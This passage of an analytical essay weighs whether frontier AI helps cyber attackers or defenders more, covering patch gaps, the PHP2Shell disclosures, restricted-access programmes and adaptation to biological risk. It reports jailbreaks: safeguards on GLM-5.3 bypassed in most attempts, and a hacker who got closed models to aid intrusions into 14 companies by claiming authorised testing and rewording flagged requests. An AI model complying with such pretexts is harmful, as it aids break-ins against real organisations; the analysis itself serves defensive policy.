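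Earlier bug-finding tools support his case. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, and symbolic execution engines work out mathematically which inputs would make it fail. Both have for years found flaws on a scale that humans cannot match. Although anyone could download them, Kapoor and Narayanan say in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the tools became mainly defensive, because defenders paid for most of their development and had better access to the systems under test. They admit that adjusting to earlier threats was painful. When self-spreading malware was new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops and search engines.

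The precedent is encouraging, but a fuzzer only reports a crash, and a human expert has to turn it into an attack. The models that AISI tested can do much of that work themselves, so they remove a shortage of skill that used to hold back both attackers and defenders.

Firefox is the best example of what defenders can do with AI. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in April 2026, after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview. That was about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that software companies used to aim only at making attacks very expensive, because removing every exploitable flaw seemed unrealistic. Mozilla now thinks that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

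In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, Mozilla believes it is nearing the bottom of the table, where the defender has found almost every flaw. The number of repairs cannot confirm this, because it doesn't show how many flaws are left.

### One missed flaw

An attacker may need only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and its owner repairs 990. If an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each of the remaining ten, the attacker has about a 40% chance of finding at least one.

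Good design can reduce this risk by making an attacker defeat several protections in turn. If the attacker needs one flaw of each of two kinds, and five of each kind remain, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 5%. Browsers, for example, limit what a web page can do even after part of the browser has failed. Many older and simpler systems have only one layer of protection.

### The delay between a repair and its users

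Repairing a flaw can also help attackers, because the change to the code shows where the flaw was. In the past, few attackers could exploit the patch gap, the time between a repair's publication and its delivery to users, because working backwards from a repair to an attack took rare expertise. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs into attacks. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 repairs to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish, so keeping code secret offers limited protection.

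An Epoch AI study in October 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), tested whether attackers could produce exploits without a restricted model. The open-weight GLM-5.3 produced exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, using only information available when each version came out. It had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. None of the companies providing the model refused the work or blocked it.

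The $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research as a whole, including building a realistic test environment. A criminal would have to pay some of that before the first attack, but much less before the next. Spending a similar sum on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack, although Ament and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger models.

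Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week. If a developer publishes a repair just after one update, users wait seven days for the next. An attacker who needs two days to turn the repair into an attack then has five days before any user can install it. Some attackers may not need to see the repair. A programmer quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) found that his AI agents could locate a flaw from only a rough idea of what it was about. That is a problem for open-source projects, which often warn some users privately before publishing a repair.

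Browsers are an easy case because most update automatically. Shane Fry of the firm RunSafe Security told Fortune in April 2026 that AI was finding flaws faster than organisations could realistically repair them, especially in factories, building systems and power grids. At that time, more than 99% of the flaws that Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview were still unrepaired. According to Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, the limits are now the work of checking reported flaws, software maintainers' time, and the speed at which users can adopt repairs.

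Kapoor and Narayanan, who are more optimistic about defence, also expect real danger for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. These organisations mostly use software that others write. They benefit when its makers find and fix more flaws, but each fix also helps attackers work out what the flaw was, and they can exploit it wherever the fix hasn't been installed. A hospital that updates slowly could therefore become less safe as more flaws are fixed.

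### The disclosures of October 2026

The number of published flaws rose steeply after AI companies began helping defenders search for them. In June 2026, notable organisations published about 1,550 serious flaws, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft fixed a record 570 flaws in its July update, about 620 in August and about 972 in September (Schneier on Security, 2026).

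So many severe flaws became public in the second half of October that people called the month "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight cases from about a week, including one in which somebody posted Linux flaws in the wrong group chat.

The worst case was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), one flaw's history goes back to a 2024 security audit, after which PHP's developers did nothing. In August 2026 a review by AI companies drew serious attention to both flaws. The few people who knew that part of PHP well were busy, and the security team worried that any fix might break other software. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months.

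*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers began trying to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches came out, and that mass attacks followed soon after the release. On 21 October, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

*PHP2Shell* reports that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026). The dates are consistent with that, since the AI companies' review came about two months before the first known attack. But finding the flaws first did not protect PHP's users, because the developers could not agree on a repair in time.

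Even experts who install a repair promptly can miss part of the problem. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) describes a flaw with the highest possible severity score in GitLab, a platform on which programmers store and manage code. The flaw affected versions going back 12 years. The Alpine Linux project updated its copy of GitLab but was still exposed, because the flaw was also in Ruby, the programming language GitLab relies on. According to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026), the project learned this after somebody tried to break in, and it rebuilt the server.

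These events made Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open-weight models, reconsider his position. In the spring, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he had welcomed a delay of 6 to 18 months before open models reproduced the abilities of closed ones. A few weeks before Black October, he went further and argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. By then, GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities, had been available for over a month, and he saw little sign of new harm.

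In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this view but says he is nervous about it. He now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software. He still distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down, and thinks only the first has happened. He also points out that a working exploit is one step in an attack. A criminal with the Firefox exploit, for example, would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

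The events of October don't strongly support either Lambert or his critics on open-weight models. AI companies carried out the review that raised the alarm about PHP, and the attackers who followed could have used any model or none. The events do show that defenders can find flaws faster than they can repair them. Lambert expects the number of new flaws to level off eventually. That would fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but nobody can tell from a rising count how close the peak is.

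### What real attacks can and cannot show

Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, says attackers use AI to write better phishing messages, copy real websites and do some of the work directly during break-ins. But in September he had seen no increase in the use of zero-days. He suspects criminals don't need them, because they still make enough money from flaws that are years old. He expects them to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack cheaply.

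Attackers are also fast. In September they exploited a different GitLab flaw one day after its disclosure, according to Arghire's *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (2026). Until late October, the security industry faced growing criticism because the harm it had warned about was slow to appear. By 27 October, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and independent researchers had confirmed successful attacks using the PHP flaws, Jones (2026) reports in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*. A day later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) described attacks in four countries by hackers linked to China, who compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected to the US government.

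This evidence does not settle whether AI has helped attackers more than defenders. Investigators can often see which flaw an intruder used, but rarely which tool found it or wrote the exploit. A good zero-day attack may go unnoticed for months, so the lack of a visible increase in attacks is only mildly reassuring. And no one can observe how many attacks would have succeeded if defenders had not repaired thousands of flaws since April.

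Even a perfect count of successful attacks would not show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. If better defences halved the chance that an attempt succeeds, but cheap AI led criminals to make three times as many attempts, successful attacks would rise by half. The count could also fall just because the police arrested a large gang.

A broader argument has the same problem. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, finds history reassuring, partly because a graph of deaths in conflict shows no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Deaths also depend on how often people choose to fight, so they can stay low even when attacking is easy, if nobody wants to attack or everyone fears retaliation.

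### Why biology is different

Copying a software fix costs almost nothing, but understanding a pathogen does not by itself protect anyone. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but no Western regulator authorised a Covid-19 vaccine for almost 11 months. Manufacturers then had to make billions of doses, and health workers had to inject them one person at a time. Better AI could shorten the design stage, but that stage was already short.

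*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls human bodies a "roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface". Its author generally favours open source but fears that attack will outpace defence in the long run, even if defenders protect infrastructure. The author considers terrorists a less central danger than a state such as North Korea gaining the ability to kill billions of people.

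Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but the conditions in their software model explain the concern about them. In that model, defence eventually wins because defenders can find every flaw with enough effort, and can stop attackers from using each flaw they find. Neither condition clearly holds for pathogens. Defenders cannot vaccinate everyone against every agent someone might make, and a vaccine that arrives after an outbreak has started does not prevent the attack.

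Their model of missile defence may be a closer comparison. If every attacking missile faces one interceptor that works 90% of the time, one missile in ten gets through. When both sides double their numbers, twice as many missiles get through. Similarly, if the authorities stop 90% of attempts to build a biological weapon, ten times as many attempts would mean ten times as many successes. They would have to stop 99% to keep the number of successes the same.

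But a biological attacker needs far more than knowledge. Kapoor and Narayanan list materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that people learn by doing. Suppose a group has a 10% chance of acquiring the scientific knowledge and a 50% chance of completing each of four practical steps. Its overall chance of success is about 0.6%. If AI raises the chance of acquiring the knowledge to 90%, the overall chance rises ninefold to about 5.6%, though the practical steps still stop most such groups.

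Defenders can intervene at these practical steps. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can screen customers' requests, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for more rigorous screening. In hacking, by contrast, an attacker may need only a computer and an internet connection. Defence depends more on prevention in biology than in hacking, because the damage is much harder to repair in time.

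### Can a stronger model always defend against a weaker one?

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if developers learn to make closed models safe, these models will have about six months to warn people and prepare before open-weight models become equally dangerous. It predicts that defenders will still have the advantage after that. The argument concerns AI systems that try to take control from humans, but it resembles the counterargument in Toner's footnote about defenders always having better models than attackers.

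Whether a stronger model protects software depends partly on whether it finds the same flaws as the attacker's model. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, a defender's model finds 90 and an attacker's weaker model finds 30. If the stronger model finds all 30 of those flaws too, the attacker gets no zero-days. If the flaws one model finds are statistically independent of those the other finds, the attacker can expect three. Similar models probably find many of the same flaws, but the stronger one is a perfect defence only if it finds every flaw the weaker one does.

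Experiments on Firefox suggest that defenders with earlier access to better models don't always find flaws before attackers do. Mozilla had been searching its code with Mythos Preview since the spring, and by autumn the best closed models were months ahead of GLM-5.3. Yet GLM-5.3's attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. The flaw could have been in new code, and Mozilla may not have used the newest models everywhere. Chrome's resistance to GLM-5.3 fits better with the idea that early access protects defenders, but that result comes from a single set of experiments on one of the world's best-defended programs.

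The owner of a vulnerable system must also have access to the stronger model. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws before attackers had a comparable model, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. All users of the repaired software could benefit, but searching a browser for flaws doesn't protect a hospital's forgotten server or a small company's custom program, which an attacker can search directly with GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They accept that the model can help defenders too.

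Slow repairs also limit how much defenders gain from having better AI than attackers, as they did for PHP's developers, who had help from AI companies. A stronger model can speed up some of the work that delayed the developers, such as testing whether a repair breaks other programs, but a hospital still has to decide when to switch off a machine that patients are using.

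## What defence consists of and how long it takes

Defenders can do more than fix software flaws once a capability has spread. Bernardi and colleagues use the term "adaptation" for anything that reduces the harm from an AI capability without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. They compare it to climate policy, in which governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming they fail to prevent. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that about 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

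### From a capability to its consequences

In this framework, harm from AI arises in five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Controls on chips, weights and access apply to the first two stages, and adaptation applies to the last three. Avoidance measures make the dangerous use harder or riskier to attempt, defence measures make an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedies limit the damage if it succeeds.

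Bernardi and colleagues work through examples such as election manipulation and terrorist attacks on infrastructure. The table applies their framework to a criminal attack on a hospital and to a biological attack.

| Stage or measure | Ransomware attack on a hospital | Release of a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can take over small networks | A company trains a model that can guide a novice through laboratory work |
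| Spread | The company publishes the weights | The company publishes the weights |
| Use | A gang attacks the hospital with the model's help | Terrorists try to make a pathogen with the model's help |
| *Avoidance* | Police cooperation across borders; keeping staff contact details away from criminals | Screening of DNA orders; prosecution of people who evade it |
| Initial harm | The gang locks the hospital's records | The release infects its first victims |
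| *Defence* | Fast repairs; a separate network for old machines | Air filters in public buildings; masks for exposed workers |
| Impact | The hospital cancels operations and turns ambulances away | An epidemic spreads |
| *Remedy* | Offline backups; plans for working on paper | Tests, isolation, treatments and vaccines |

Several modest measures can together give strong protection if they act at different stages. Suppose gangs make ten serious attempts a year on a group of hospitals, a fifth of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves their chance of success and remedies halve the cost of each success, the expected loss falls to $1.25 million. But the measures must not all fail together. For example, a backup on the same network as the patient records doesn't help if the gang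 can lock both.

Bernardi and colleagues describe choosing and maintaining such measures as a repeated three-step cycle: identifying and assessing a risk, comparing possible responses, and carrying out the best ones while measuring how well they work. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep doing this, which is broader than the usual meaning of withstanding attacks and recovering from them.

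The hospital's managers might start with AISI's finding that a downloadable model sometimes took over a small network with sensible protections, and ask whether their own network is better protected. They could then compare replacing their old scanners, which might take years, with moving the scanners to a separate network and keeping backups offline, which might take weeks. After choosing the quicker measures, they could test the backups by restoring the records. If that took five days and the hospital could work on paper for only two, they would need a better response.

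To prepare for a biological attack, a health ministry could begin with tests of how much a model helps novices, and ask experts which practical steps still stop them. It could compare the cost of mandatory DNA screening with that of air filters and a stockpile of masks. If it chose screening, it could send DNA suppliers harmless test orders and count how many they flagged. Remedies are harder to measure, because a country cannot rehearse a pandemic at full scale the way a hospital can rehearse its recovery every month.

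### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Governments can try to have protective technologies ready before a dangerous technology arrives. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, take low-emission energy as their model. Policies that helped it to develop sooner have reduced the harm from fossil fuels, and they think similar changes in timing could reduce the risks from synthetic biology and AI. They adapt the idea from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

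The online summary *Differential technology development preprint on the concept* lists three kinds of technology that reduce the risk from a dangerous one. A safety technology, such as training a model to refuse hacking requests, modifies the dangerous technology itself. A defensive technology, such as a system that tests and installs security fixes automatically, leaves it unchanged but reduces the harm. A substitute, such as solar power in place of coal, provides similar benefits with less risk. A good substitute for a hacking model would repair code well but write exploits badly, which is hard to achieve because the skills overlap.

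The approach only works if someone can predict what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can still help late in a harmful technology's spread.

General resilience spending depends much less on prediction than differential technology development does. A hospital's backup generator is useful in a storm, a fuel shortage or a cyberattack. Installing security fixes automatically, by contrast, is most valuable if hospitals can do it before criminals can turn each fix into an exploit within a day. Differential technology development can therefore achieve more for the same money if the forecast is right, but can waste the money otherwise.

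Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a more political version, which he calls "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. In *d/acc* (2025), he calls for people to develop technologies that make defence easier without giving central authorities more power. He argues that the authorities can themselves be the source of danger, citing governments that funded risky virus research. He also opposes a general slowdown, because technology has done so much good and because whoever cheats on a slowdown gets ahead.

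Buterin illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has helped stop two earlier outbreaks. When a new virus appears, people download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine at any modern medical facility are due within weeks, but most people never need the vaccine. Buildings already filter their air heavily, and 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The virus disappears in two months.

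The air filters in this story would not stop the epidemic on their own, but added to masks and isolation they turn growth into decline. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and masks and isolation prevent 80% of the infections that the cooperative 60% would otherwise cause. Each person then infects 1.56 others on average, so 1,000 cases grow to about 85,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If filters also halve transmission, each person infects only 0.78 others, and the tenth round has about 83 new cases.

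Buterin takes seriously the objection that building defences could take half a century, when powerful AI may be only a few years away. In case it is that close, he would make people legally liable for harm from AI. If liability proved too weak, he would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

He also wants technologies that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying. A model that finds software flaws does not clearly qualify, since attackers can use the same flaws. AI companies have tried to give defenders the advantage by letting them use such models first.

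### Giving defenders the strongest models first

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this strategy "differential access" and describes three levels of restriction. Developers should promote low-risk hacking tools to all defenders, manage access to riskier ones through identity checks and monitoring, and by default deny access to the most dangerous, with exceptions for a few defenders. The right level depends on what the model can do, how important a defender's systems are and whether the defender can use the model safely. Even a highly restricted model can help defenders who have no access to it. For example, a government that keeps a model to itself could use it to attack a company's network at the company's request, so that the company learns its weaknesses.

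Anthropic's Project Glasswing is close to the restrictive end. It began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, most of which found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. The model also helped one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Anthropic published these figures for serious flaws on 22 May:

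| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible serious flaws found by the model | 6,202 |
| Those that reviewers had checked | 1,752 |
| Those that proved real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to the projects' maintainers, including some without a full check | 530 |
| Reported flaws that the maintainers had fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, but this presumably counts only the flaws that maintainers have fixed. Anthropic also gives reasons to expect the 14% to rise. Maintainers conventionally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that period remained. Anthropic had also probably missed some fixes that were released without an announcement. But some maintainers had so much to do that they asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

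Assuming maintainers made all 75 fixes in the six weeks after the launch, the other 455 would take about eight more months at the same pace. Anthropic estimated that its scans had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in all, and fixing them all at that pace would take six years. The pace should rise as maintainers get help and use AI to write fixes, but it would have to be roughly 10 to 20 times as fast to finish within the four to seven months that open-weight models have recently needed to catch up.

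Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on sale. They did not have to find a volunteer, explain the flaw and wait for a reply. Much of the delay in open-source software therefore comes from a shortage of maintainers' time, and models that are better at finding flaws make that shortage worse.

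The security expert Bruce Schneier is more suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he finds it odd that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws, objects that Anthropic withheld the details, and denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. But withholding them also means outsiders have to trust the company's count until the fixes are out.

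In June, Anthropic added about 150 partner organisations in more than 15 countries. Many of them work in power, water, healthcare and communications, or maintain software that many others rely on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The 200 or so partners it had then were at most 0.2% of that number. Choosing suppliers whose fixes protect many customers makes such a small group more useful, but it does not help find mistakes in a hospital's own settings.

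Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3, a downloadable model of similar ability, was available by the autumn, before six months had passed.

### OpenAI's wider programme

OpenAI has given more defenders access to its models. In April it demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to about 50 US government specialists and briefed state governments and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). By September its Daybreak programme had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. The programme's Blue tier provides OpenAI's ordinary models for common defensive work, and its Red tier gives selected organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks.

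OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion of subsidised access, training and technical help, which OpenAI aims to deliver within six months. It gives priority to US water and electricity companies, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. If 100,000 organisations shared the money equally, each would get $10,000. That could pay for a lot of searching for vulnerabilities, but not for an engineer to install the fixes.

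Small organisations may be unable to use a frontier model even if it is free. TechInformed reports that OpenAI plans to reach hospitals, school districts and water utilities through intermediaries, such as companies that manage other organisations' security. This lets one skilled team protect many clients, but makes that team a more valuable target. Criminals already abuse the tools that such companies use to control their clients' computers remotely.

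Both programmes also favour the United States and its allies. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* described NATO's use of the company's models, at up to 300 billion tokens a month. A clinic in a poor country is less likely to qualify for early access, while attackers everywhere can use a model as soon as it is published.

OpenAI set out what it wants from governments in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* on 21 October, the day PHP's developers released their emergency repairs. The document says defenders have a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give them an advantage. It asks governments to require those who develop, run, sell access to or use AI models to secure the systems they control. It also calls for more investment in fixing old problems such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance.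 OpenAI would gain customers if governments took its advice to give defenders advanced AI. But the document also proposes duties for OpenAI, and it draws on the company's failure to contain the models that attacked Hugging Face.

### Does restriction disarm the defenders?

Saxe objects that restricting the strongest models keeps them from defenders while attackers use open-weight ones. He thinks attackers are unlikely to rely much on closed models, because the developers' security teams watch for abuse and block it. He therefore wants companies to offer their models' best hacking capabilities to all customers, while monitoring use and responding quickly to misuse. He also favours releasing stronger American open-weight models, because he considers it more dangerous for Western companies to depend on Chinese ones.

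*Asymmetry by Design* warns of a similar problem, an "offensive overhang", in which organisations become more vulnerable because attackers are using a capability that their defenders cannot get.

Anthropic replies that monitoring is not yet good enough. It wrote in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing a model like Mythos Preview. Safeguards would also have to be precise, because a filter that blocks every request about exploits blocks defenders too. Anthropic said it was working towards a general release and would give more defenders access in the meantime.

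This reply is convincing only while the restricted model can do things that downloadable models cannot. In April, Mythos Preview was the only model that had taken over "The Last Ones", so a general release could have given criminals a new ability. By December, anyone could download a model about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking small networks, so keeping that skill from defenders no longer denied attackers much. *Asymmetry by Design* sensibly suggests that once open models match a restricted one, its developer should consider promoting it as widely as possible. Restriction still makes sense for abilities that only the newest closed models have.

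Saxe and Anthropic agree on much of what defenders should do now. Saxe lists weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, such as administrator login pages that anyone on the internet can reach, accounts without a second login check, and software with known flaws. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second login check and thorough activity records, because these help even when a fix arrives late. None of this requires a frontier model, so a hospital outside the access programmes can still make itself much harder to attack.

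### Months of warning

The recent open-weight lag in hacking suggests that defenders have four to seven months of warning. The warning time for biology is unknown. The table compares the main defensive measures with the four-to-seven-month warning. The figures for masks and vaccine factories are illustrative, and the text below explains them.

| Measure | Time | Cost | Possible within 4–7 months? |
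|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a software fix | Two weeks on average for serious open-source flaws that maintainers have fixed | Mostly the time of skilled people | Yes for one flaw, but not for thousands at the pace of May 2026 |
| Installing fixes | About a week for browsers, months or longer for many other systems | Staff time and interruptions to service | Yes where updates are automatic |
| Replacing old systems | Often years or decades | Varies too widely for one figure | Rarely |
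| Screening DNA orders | Quick for a willing company, perhaps years for a common international rule | Software, and experts to review doubtful orders | Only in part |
| Stockpiling protective equipment | Depends on spare factory capacity | $100 million for 10 million masks at $10 each | Possibly, if governments order early |
| Vaccine capacity | Almost 11 months from the genome to the first Western authorisation for Covid-19, then mass production | Worth up to about $10 billion a year if it saves one month | No, unless the factories already exist |

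Patching is the fastest of these measures, but attackers are getting faster. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) says that the time between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has fallen from months to days, and sometimes hours. Developers can take two weeks to write a fix if nobody else knows about the flaw, but once it is public, an organisation that takes two weeks to install the fix may be attacked first.

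Even rich companies find the work demanding. OpenAI's *The Defense Factory* describes a recent effort to find and fix flaws across the company, in which more than 250 people worked as urgently as they would during a real attack. One person would need nearly five years to put in the hours that 250 people work in a week, and a small water company may have only one person to do the work.

Old systems are the hardest part of software defence, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they can go unpatched for decades. As Anthropic suggests, AI can help rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common kinds of flaw, but engineers still have to test the new version and switch off whatever depends on the old one. A power company with only a few months to act can more realistically disconnect an old controller from the internet than replace it.

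Screening DNA orders means comparing each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. A single company can start on its own, but a terrorist can order from any supplier that does not screen, so the benefit depends on nearly all suppliers taking part. Governments needed more than eight years to get from the first international rule on intrusion software to a workable American version, and a rule on DNA screening could be slow for similar reasons.

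Masks need no new research and work against many pathogens, so a government can buy them before it knows what the threat is. At an assumed price of $10 each, reusable masks for 10 million health, transport and utility workers would cost $100 million, plus storage and replacement. Once a pandemic begins, every country wants masks at once, so the government has to order them during the warning period.

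Vaccines are slower because factories have to be built before production can start. AI Impacts' estimates imply that each month of the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States at least $400 billion. If a pandemic of that size happens once in 40 years, spare factory capacity that shortens it by one month is worth about $10 billion a year to the United States alone. But the capacity would save that month only if trials and regulatory approval were also fast enough.

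Months of warning are enough to fix a limited number of flaws, isolate old machines, rehearse recovery and buy masks. Replacing infrastructure and building vaccine factories takes longer, so that work has to begin before anyone knows which model will create the danger.

### Why defence lacks money

Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that organisations that run essential services have long lacked the money, staff and time to improve their defences. Part of the reason is that whoever pays for defence gets only a small share of the benefit. Suppose 100 companies use the same free software, each expects to lose $20,000 from its flaws, and fixing the flaws would cost $500,000. The fixes would save the companies $2 million in total, but no single company would spend $500,000 to save $20,000, and the volunteers who maintain the software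 may have no budget.

The organisation that pays for defence may also escape much of the damage from an attack. When criminals shut down a hospital, patients and neighbouring hospitals are harmed too. Defence is also hard to justify to voters or shareholders, because when no attack happens, they can't tell whether good security prevented one or nobody tried.

Bernardi and colleagues give three further reasons why societies fail to adapt even when experts know what to do. Too few people may understand the danger, institutions may lack the skill and money to act, and countries may fail to coordinate. Governments took decades to act effectively against smoking after its dangers were well known. They have much less time to respond to AI, and the agencies responsible for it have to compete with AI companies for staff.

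Governments can pay for shared defences directly, because they can collect a little from everyone who benefits. In August, more than 150 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which asks governments to fund protection for essential services that lack enough staff or money. Governments can also use their own purchases to raise standards, since a supplier that improves its software for one large customer usually improves it for the rest. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* says the US government and companies should track breaches together to recognise similar attacks and decide which fixes are most urgent.

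Buterin suggests making neglect of security more expensive by holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This could work well for a large cloud company that has been saving money on security. A village water company could not afford the damages or the security needed to avoid them, so it would need a subsidy as well.

Even a well-funded government cannot protect everything. Estonia has faced large-scale cyberattacks since 2007. Raieste and colleagues, who include senior Estonian officials, argue that a small country cannot match its attackers' spending, because AI lowers the cost of attacks faster than the cost of defence. They want each government to decide in advance which services must not fail and to protect those first, so that no single attack is decisive. A country might choose emergency calls, payments and electricity,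 and accept that some other services will go down and need time to recover.

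## How delay and defence depend on each other

Even a country that protects only its most important services needs time to do so, and controls on AI can provide some of that time. In 2025 Toner proposed the term "adaptation buffer" for the period that starts when experts can clearly forecast a dangerous capability and ends when almost anyone can get a model that has it. The period may start before any company has built such a model.

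Each capability has its own buffer. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun by 2025, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. She concluded that work on countermeasures should start then.

Governments and companies can lengthen a buffer by starting it earlier, through better forecasts, or by ending it later, through limited delays such as companies keeping their newest models private for some months. Toner praises AI companies for aiding forecasts with uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a biological weapon. An earlier forecast takes nothing away from users and requires no agreement with China, but it only helps if people believe it and act on it. Forecasting is also difficult because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, developers often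 learn what a model can do only after training it.

In hacking, the open-weight lag gives a rough idea of how long the buffer lasts. AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months and describes it as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. But defenders don't get that time against attackers who can misuse closed models as soon as they go on sale. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told them he was doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request.

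If delay is a buffer that gives defenders time to prepare, both delay and defence need effort, and the right split between them depends mainly on how fast defenders can work.

### Repair against spread

Suppose that every system is exposed to a new kind of attack when the buffer opens, and that defenders halve the exposed share every *h* months. If the buffer lasts *B* months, the share still exposed when the capability spreads is

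2^(−*B*/*h*)

The values in the table are illustrative.

| Length of buffer (*B*) | Time to halve exposure (*h*) | Share still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 50% |
| 9 months | 6 months | 35% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 25% |
| 9 months | 3 months | 12.5% |

Only the ratio of *B* to *h* matters, so doubling the buffer helps as much as doubling the speed of repair. But if nobody repairs anything, every system is still exposed when the buffer ends, however long it lasts.

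Faster spread can also leave defenders worse off even if they repair systems as quickly as before. By the midpoints of AISI's estimates, the open-weight lag in hacking fell from about eight months in 2025 to about five and a half in July 2026. If defenders halve their exposure every six months, 40% of systems are still exposed after eight months and 53% after five and a half.

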